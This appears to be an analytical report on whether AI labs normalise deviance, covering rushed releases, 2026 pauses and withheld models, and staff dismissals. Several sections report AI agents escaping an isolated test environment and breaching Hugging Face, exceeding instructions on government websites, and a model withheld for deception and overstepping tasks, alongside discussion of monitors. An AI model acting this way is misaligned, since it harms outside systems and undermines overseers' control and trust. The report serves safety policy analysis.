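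On the night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, warned that cold could stop the O-rings from sealing. They advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature at the coldest previous launch. They strongly suspected a problem but had incomplete data, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the objection after NASA's managers challenged the engineers' reasoning. To stop the launch, the engineers would have had to prove that it was unsafe, although engineers had previously had to show that a flight was safe.

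Vaughan's most unsettling finding was that the managers hadn't knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. They had largely followed the rules, and they believed the launch was safe. A safe record had misled them, although it was much weaker evidence than it seemed. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If each flight had carried the same risk $p$ of disaster, a run of 24 safe flights would still have had a 5% chance of happening when

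$$(1 - p)^{24} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.12$$

The record was therefore consistent with a risk as high as 12% per flight. AI labs have even less reason to be reassured by past releases, because each new model can do things that earlier ones could not.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, September 2026) argues that AI labs face the same conditions. It takes four mechanisms from Vaughan's work and later studies. Pressure to produce makes safety work look like an obstacle. Past success gives false assurance. The division of labour keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, which Vaughan called structural secrecy. Overseers become too close to the organisations they oversee, or too dependent on them. For example, Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf before two of the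 planes crashed.

Barkett and colleagues concede that their evidence is consistent with normalisation but doesn't prove it, because the full record of such a process usually emerges only after a disaster. The organisations could instead be learning under difficult conditions. To distinguish the two, Barkett and colleagues suggest looking at when a lab changes its rules. A lab that is learning should change them after new information about safety, while a drifting lab should loosen them in response to competition. This test is sensible but hard to apply now, because some lab has a major launch every few weeks and almost any rule change will fall close to one.

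### Which releases fit the pattern

Normalisation requires a standard, a departure from it, and then a period in which people come to treat the departure as ordinary, so a hurried or mistaken release isn't enough to show it.

| Release | What happened to the standard | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | Microsoft had little experience to base one on, and tightened its limits within days | Haste |
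| Bard | Executives knew of the objections and went ahead with a limited launch | A deliberate trade-off |
| GPT-4o and o3 | OpenAI regretted a week of testing in 2024 and defended days in 2025 | Partly normalisation, partly automation |
| Sycophantic update | OpenAI made its rules stricter afterwards | A gap in the tests |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google treated a widely available model as not yet due for a full report | Normalisation |
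| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic narrowed one requirement eight days before launch | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic replaced tests that had stopped working with staff opinion | A lack of better tests, with some risk of normalisation |

OpenAI's test periods fit Vaughan's account most closely. In 2024 its staff wanted to avoid repeating a one-week test. Less than a year later, with no catastrophe in between, the company described testing over a period of days as a good balance. Better automation could justify that change, and OpenAI could support its case by publishing how many hours human experts spent on each model and which tests it had dropped. If expert hours had held steady as the test periods got shorter, the claim that OpenAI had normalised rushed testing would mostly fail.

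In 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available without a safety report. Google could say it had broken no promise because it defined a release narrowly and called the model "experimental." It had used the same label in 2023 to excuse flaws in Bard, which was then a new product. OpenAI's description of GPT-4.1 as "not a frontier model" had a similar effect. When several companies make such exceptions within a few months, each can cite the others as evidence that the practice is normal.

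The sycophantic update resembles the Challenger launch in one respect. In both cases, experienced people had a suspicion they couldn't quantify, and managers preferred the numbers. But OpenAI withdrew the update within days and gave testers' doubts more weight, whereas normalisation would have meant accepting the flattery and shipping slightly more of it next time.

In Anthropic's case, the staff survey is more worrying than the security change because a lab can repeat it. If staff opinion clears one model and nothing goes wrong, using it to clear the next will seem more natural, even as models get closer to the threshold. Anthropic said in the system card that such evaluations might have to depend more on expert judgement. In November 2026 it declared that it had met a later version of the threshold, which is some evidence that it still took the question seriously, though the declaration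 had few consequences.

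## Releases delayed, restricted or withheld

Labs have also held models back, and they did so repeatedly in 2026. The reasons for a delay can be as hard to judge as the reasons for a hurried launch. A lab that cites safety may also be delaying a model because the product is unfinished, the government ordered the delay, or the lab has very little to lose by waiting.

Anthropic's first delay came before any lab had a frontier safety framework. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because the technology was so new that it wasn't sure how safe the model was. No rule or official required the delay. Anthropic lost the chance to be first, since ChatGPT came out months before Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023. By then rivals had nearly caught up, which helped to end the delay regardless of what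 Anthropic had learned about Claude's safety.

In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could help an amateur make a weapon. It launched the model with the stricter ASL-3 protections instead of delaying the release to find out whether they were necessary. The burden fell mainly on the engineers who built the protections and on users whose harmless questions the filters blocked.

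### Mythos and the government's restrictions

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to selected organisations that could use it to repair their own systems. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this, because its thresholds concern weapons and AI research rather than hacking. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else, and other organisations went without a powerful defensive tool.

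Other customers waited about two months. In June, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, with new safeguards that it considered sufficient for a wider release. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

The US government then imposed its own restrictions. Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, which limit foreign access to sensitive technology. Nolan reports that officials later found similar capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI had to delay the full rollout and divide the model into tiers with restricted access. Anthropic eventually got permission to restore access to its models. Nolan describes the administration as acting with few rules and little transparency, so it is hard to know what evidence satisfied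 the officials.

In early August the administration briefed some companies on a framework for evaluating models before release. According to Axios, the companies still had basic questions about how long a review would take and who would have access to the models.

These restrictions reveal little about either lab's culture, because neither lab had a choice. They also applied to customers, whereas the most serious incident of the summer began inside OpenAI.

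### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's first pause

In July, two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were searching for the answers to the cybersecurity test OpenAI was giving them.

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when OpenAI connected the activity to its own tests days later. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. Outside investigators then examined the incident. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions the discovery that the agents had built their own message board.

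OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every test in which a model could use tools. The incident therefore showed that OpenAI had misjudged where the danger lay, and that its isolation was weak.

OpenAI first stopped its research systems from running frontier models that could execute code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, it strengthened the isolation of its research systems, had testers attack them, and extended its monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

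OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, the level at which its framework requires a halt. Nolan reported that several outside experts thought the incident might have reached that level. OpenAI did not confirm this, and it paused without first settling the question.

OpenAI did not restart all of its research after two weeks. It reviewed each kind of research separately, and on August 18 a significant number of projects had yet to meet the new security standard. OpenAI gave priority to moving safety and alignment research into the more secure systems. It wrote that the changes had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figures.

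### Astra's Critical rating

On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model that was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release.

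OpenAI treated a suspicion as enough reason not to continue as before. But it stopped only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and continued some training and testing under stricter controls. Whether this fulfilled a promise to halt development depends on whether those controls were the safeguards that the framework requires, which is left to OpenAI to judge under the framework.

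OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests that used tricks to get round the model's restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra did not refuse the other 8.5%, OpenAI added filters and monitoring outside the model.

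OpenAI based another test on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard or impossible cybersecurity tasks and left a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is good evidence that OpenAI had reduced a known problem, but weaker evidence about problems it had not yet seen, because it designed the test after learning what to look for.

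On August 28, OpenAI restarted its large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra, after putting the new safety and security requirements in place. If the run had been on hold since the July pause, the hold lasted at least four weeks. OpenAI continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after the public warning and two days after confirming the rating. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses would get it first so that they could fix vulnerabilities. OpenAI initially limited access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

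OpenAI had never announced a release date for Astra, so outsiders cannot calculate how many days of sales it lost to the delay. The delay did not keep OpenAI from competing at the frontier. Greg Brockman, the company's president, called the model a "generational leap" and suggested that people might eventually see it as the arrival of artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

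### Why OpenAI paused in August and Anthropic did not

On August 14, Anthropic argued that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later, OpenAI announced a two-week pause and a continuing hold on its largest run. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called this "a bit of a script flip", because Anthropic had usually been more cautious in public than OpenAI.

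A pause does not necessarily indicate a stronger safety culture. OpenAI had a lot to fix after its models escaped from a test environment. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, but they did so through internet access the tests had accidentally given them, not by breaking out of isolation. If Anthropic's safeguards were better to begin with, it had less reason to pause.

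That defence has limits, because mistakenly connecting a dangerous test to the internet is also a failure of containment, though people rather than models caused it. Anthropic's case for continuing also depended heavily on its belief that its models had no severe hidden misalignment, because in its August Risk Report it expressed only modest confidence in the safeguards if the models did have such misalignment. Altman, by contrast, said OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI may have had worse models, or it may have been quicker to recognise a problem both labs shared.

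Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considered the pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing means giving a lab enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than waiting for a fixed period. Comparing the two labs by that standard is better than counting the days each one stopped, but it requires knowing what standard each lab had to meet and how close it was to meeting it.

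Neither lab stopped altogether. By early September, Anthropic was also promising to say more about how it would contribute to a coordinated slowdown. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

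### September's pause and two withheld models

OpenAI paused again on September 25. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes one case in which agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The agents did not appear to have disclosed any private information, but OpenAI was concerned enough to warn the agencies.

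Three days later, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for unauthorised access to Australian government websites in June and admitted that the company should have responded better. These incidents happened before OpenAI introduced its August safeguards, so they don't show that the safeguards failed. But after fixing the problems it knew about in August, OpenAI still had others to find in its own records. The training run that staff took hours to stop on September 20 tested the safeguards more directly.

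OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It ended the pause on October 1, after less than a week. The company later described pausing the training and testing of its most capable models as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*. It also expected to "hit pause" again as other issues emerged.

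During this second pause, on September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The upgrade was expected to handle tasks with less human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*), but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond its assigned tasks without asking for directions. It had also become more persistent (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*), which is useful in an agent except when the agent meets a restriction it should respect.

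The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for deception, so OpenAI relied on an internal alignment standard. After a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users, OpenAI had promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, and it kept that promise here.

Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra probably did OpenAI little harm, because its customers already had new products. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before. It never released GPT-6.1 Astra, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Mowshowitz recorded in his newsletter.

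On September 30, Google announced that for now it would give only a limited group access to Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model. Digital Journal attributed the decision to safety concerns. Google's framework allows such staged access. Two weeks later, the company set out its approach to the model's safety in a post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

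Google initially limited access to Argon, which it had not done with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The announcement also signaled to customers that Google, after trailing its rivals for much of the year, now had a model powerful enough to withhold.

### How much Anthropic's six-week delay achieves

Anthropic has since delayed its next model's pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment. Amodei announced the delay on November 30. He wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

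Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard that the company had recently set for itself, and did not claim that the Responsible Scaling Policy required it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, reached a much lower figure. Lifland reports that, in the group's model, the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. He thinks this is a slight underestimate.

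The figure is so low because Anthropic has not stopped its research. Its staff can keep developing better training methods and testing them on smaller models, then use the results when the large run begins in January. Delaying one run mostly changes the order of the work, unless the rest of the work was waiting on that run.

Anthropic also promised that, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. This promise could have a larger effect because the wait recurs with every generation and interrupts the process by which each model speeds up work on the next. If there were six more generations, as Olle Häggström supposes for the sake of argument, the waits would add up to 84 days. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only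 slightly worse.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate what would happen if companies limited the share of their computing power that they spend on making AI more capable. The estimates are as follows:

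| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait after every new frontier model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait after every new frontier model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait after every new frontier model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Rapid self-improvement of AI | About a year |

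These numbers depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up its own development. The estimates for the 14-day wait also assume that Anthropic will keep the wait in place throughout that process, but Anthropic has called it an experiment. Even with these uncertainties, the difference between a few days and a year is large enough to matter.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had earlier likened Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50 km/h when, in his view, the only safe course was to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he revised the 50 km/h to 85 km/h.

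But the forecast estimates only how much later dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic said its purpose was to secure the next model's weights before they existed, and the delay gave it six more weeks to do that. If its engineers fix an important weakness in that time, the delay could prevent a theft even though it barely slows AI progress. Otherwise, the forecast's two to three days is a fair measure of what the delay achieved.

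### Rival explanations for restraint

Culture is one possible reason for these decisions, but labs may also have followed written rules, responded to the government, protected their business or lacked the computing power to proceed. The table compares the cases by what required the restraint and who decided when it could end.

| Case | Length | What required it | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude | About six months | Nothing formal | Anthropic |
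| Claude Mythos Preview | About two months until a safer version | Nothing formal | Anthropic |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Several weeks | Export controls | US government |
| OpenAI's July pause | Two weeks, longer for some work | Nothing formal | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27 days from warning to release | Preparedness Framework | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's September pause | Less than a week | Nothing formal | OpenAI |
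| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | An internal alignment standard | OpenAI replaced it in November |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Open-ended when announced | Google's own decision | Google |
| Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | A new internal standard | Due to begin training in January |

Written rules best explain the Astra case. OpenAI had defined the Critical threshold in advance, and it announced a slowdown the day after deciding that Astra might have reached it. The rule also let outsiders compare OpenAI's conduct with a published promise. They could not do this for GPT-6.1 Astra, which missed an internal standard. Rules do not explain most of the other cases. For example, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed its next model.

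The government directly caused the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6. It may have influenced other decisions indirectly, since a lab might delay or restrict a model itself in the hope of avoiding an order. OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives met President Trump, and Google restricted Argon the day after the meeting. But Trump had just told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so neither company had much reason to expect him to demand a delay. Fear of a government order explains the labs' caution in June and July better than their caution in late September.

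Commercial interest is harder to rule out, because caution can be good for business. An analysis from Fudan University describes Anthropic as building a safety narrative that reinforces its market position. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay. One morning's trading can't establish that investors were rewarding the delay, but it is evidence that they don't always punish delays.

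OpenAI also had business reasons to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Few companies want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. If so, culture and commercial interest overlap, since executives who are careless about safety can lose researchers who care about it.

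A delay caused by a shortage of computing power could look exactly like one made out of caution. One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next six weeks on later stages of training. Another replied that using such a public announcement as cover would probably provoke a whistleblower.

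Neither comment is evidence of what Anthropic did with its chips. To find out, Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. Anthropic gave up little by delaying if the chips reserved for pretraining went to other work on capabilities, and more if they went to safety research or to customers. A shortage of chips is a poor explanation for OpenAI's September pause, which began within hours of its disclosure, and would not explain withholding a finished model because of deception.

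Culture is most convincing as an explanation for a release decision when a lab gives something up before an accident or an order forces it to. OpenAI's two pauses are weaker evidence of culture's influence, because each followed incidents that had embarrassed the company or were about to. Its decisions on Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra are stronger evidence, because it acted on results from its own tests. Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude is stronger still, because the company had no framework to obey and no reputation for safety to protect. Its latest delay also came without a known incident, but OpenAI had by then lost time to two pauses, so Anthropic was less likely to fall behind by waiting six weeks.

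## Whether staff and directors can stop a release

Executives themselves ordered most of the delays of 2026. A lab's culture is tested harder when executives want to launch and someone else objects. A written rule does little to help an objector who would lose their job for invoking it. Staff are often the first to know about a problem, and directors can overrule a chief executive, but both have found their power limited, most publicly at OpenAI.

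### The attempt to remove Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The board ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its members owed their duty to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors. Four of the six directors made the decision: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. They gave the public no examples of what Altman had done.

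In May 2024, Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Altman replied that he significantly disagreed with her recollection. According to Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that a safety board OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft began testing GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. OpenAI's directors learned of the test from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway.

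Altman returned within five days. Microsoft had offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had come to regret the dismissal, signed it too. Many signatories had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for staff to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

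A law firm then reviewed the affair. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that trust had broken down and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. It also found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. These findings are compatible with much of Toner's account, since directors can stop trusting what an executive tells them about safety reviews without believing that any product is dangerous.

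The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make anyone keep working for OpenAI without him. Another board might still be able to overrule a popular chief executive. These directors gave staff no evidence for their drastic decision, and some employees might have supported it if the board had explained the missing approvals. The revolt also showed how much power employees have when they act together. If most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave over a dangerous model, executives would find it very hard to launch it.

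Anthropic's trustees can replace directors, but they too would struggle to enforce a decision if most employees sided with the founders.

In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until its safety concerns were addressed. A delay is easier to impose than a dismissal because it doesn't force staff to choose between the board and their chief executive. But the committee has to hear about a problem before the launch, and in 2022 the directors learned about the test in India by luck.

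### Jan Leike and the promised computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, to be used over four years. OpenAI did not keep the promise. Even if it had, the company was growing quickly, so the pledged amount would have been a shrinking share of its total computing power.

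Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, days after the launch of GPT-4o, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. The same month, *Fortune* cited about half a dozen people in reporting that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never delivered the computing power it had promised.

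Leike joined Anthropic soon afterwards, so he was not a neutral judge of which lab cared more about safety. But his complaint about computing power was specific, and OpenAI could have answered it with figures.

A lab can weaken its safety staff without overruling them by underfunding their work. Underfunded researchers may be unable to run the experiments they would need to support an objection at a launch meeting. This does the most harm under a capability-first default, because that is when objectors most need evidence.

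### The cost of speaking after leaving

The week Leike resigned, *Vox* reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said his shares had made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

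Altman said he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. *Vox* then published company documents that contained the provision and his signature. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI released former employees from the promise, unless the company had made a matching promise to them.

Until then, outsiders could learn almost nothing from the silence of former OpenAI employees. Other pressures remained after the agreements ended. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that researchers who tried to publish work on the risks of artificial general intelligence had faced a "chilling effect", and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what they could publish.

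Anthropic, like OpenAI, had used such clauses. In July 2024 one of its co-founders acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included them, and said the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. That October, Anthropic put a similar promise into its Responsible Scaling Policy.

In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked labs not to retaliate against people who publicly share "risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A lab would have reason to resist this, because an employee who misjudged the risk could reveal a dangerous technique or a trade secret. But if staff can only complain internally, the lab they are complaining about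 decides whether the complaint goes any further.

### Departures in 2026

OpenAI lost several more safety leaders in 2026. In February, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven members to other groups and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Achiam later resigned, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left within days of him. By mid-August, Axios had also reported the departures of Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had stayed less than a year.

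When Heidecke left, Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate. Gizmodo suggested that the turnover might simply reflect a young industry repeatedly discovering that it needed a different structure. It found no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to launch products sooner.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, a column about the 2024 letter, offers a less charitable explanation. It describes a pattern across technology companies in which executives set up a team to worry about harm, lose enthusiasm and gradually cut its funding. When its members complain in public, the company dissolves the team in a reorganisation and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. The superalignment team's history fits this pattern closely. The evidence that the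 mission alignment team fits it is thinner, because its members kept their jobs and Achiam got a new title.

The safety office kept some power despite the turnover. Saachi Jain took over from Heidecke, at first on an interim basis, and within months OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for falling short of its alignment standard. Frequent departures could still weaken the office less visibly, since a new head may not know what promises a predecessor got from executives after the last rushed launch.

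The most prominent resignation at Anthropic was by Jacob Coxon, who worked on making models more capable through pretraining. He announced on September 8 that he was leaving because Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

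Coxon had left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. *Anthropic Researcher Quits Over 'Out-of-Control' AI Fears* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that he found Anthropic's safety efforts earnest, but concluded that no company could build artificial general intelligence responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He objected to the strategy of leading the field, which only the company's leaders could change. No hotline or compliance officer could have resolved this objection, because he did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule.

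Important staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's warning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*), which suggests they felt safe doing so. But Amodei was also warning about the speed of AI development, so agreeing with Coxon was less risky than it would have been to publicly oppose a launch Amodei wanted.

### A warning before the Hugging Face attack

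Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats described this exchange in an October letter to Altman, citing *The New York Times*. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter.

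If the account is accurate, staff identified the weakness and told the right people, but the launch schedule took priority. OpenAI had said the monitoring was missing because it underestimated the model. The warnings make that explanation less satisfying, because employees had asked for monitoring that would have mattered precisely if the company underestimated a model.

A later test suggests that the advice might have helped. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI announced that it had replayed the records of the attack through its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. OpenAI built those monitors after the attack, so an earlier system might have performed worse, but even a much shorter warning would have given staff time to shut the agents down.

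### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the attack. Wang was a programme manager who, according to the three, had coined the term "pacing", which staff across the industry used in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter.

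OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). A research leader wrote in a memo to staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

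The three published a letter on October 8 and gave separate accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, and NPR report these:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
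| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and IT staff did not remove it when she asked |

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) later reported that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert over the messaging app Signal. Constantin identifies the expert as Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, a safety organisation that had examined the Hugging Face attack alongside METR. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set their chats with him to delete messages automatically.

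OpenAI has not shown publicly what the three shared or why it was confidential. The deleted messages don't settle the matter, because people set messages to delete for ordinary privacy as well as to hide leaks. The deletions may also have removed the best evidence for either side. The researchers can't easily prove that they never sent something.

OpenAI may have legal or security reasons not to publish its evidence, but those reasons don't explain why it would refuse to give the researchers themselves a written account, if Korbak is right that he received none. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them. The claim that OpenAI used the rules as a pretext would be much weaker if the company has also dismissed people with no connection to safety or outside evaluators for similar violations.

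Earlier dismissals raise similar doubts. In 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had shared a memo about weak security with the board. He says the company told him the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his departure. In January 2026, it dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false" (KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*).

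In each case OpenAI gave a reason unrelated to dissent, and the dismissed employee rejected it. The repetition makes retaliation more plausible. However, people who raise concerns are unusually likely to share documents, so a company enforcing its secrecy rules honestly would dismiss some of them too.

Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may discourage other staff. Employees who don't know which conversation with METR led to Korbak's dismissal will probably talk to METR less. OpenAI could reduce their fear of being dismissed by publishing clear rules on what staff may share with approved evaluators, without revealing anything about the three people it dismissed.

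### Which warnings the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose work at a frontier developer involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law's rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, they can report this to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it.

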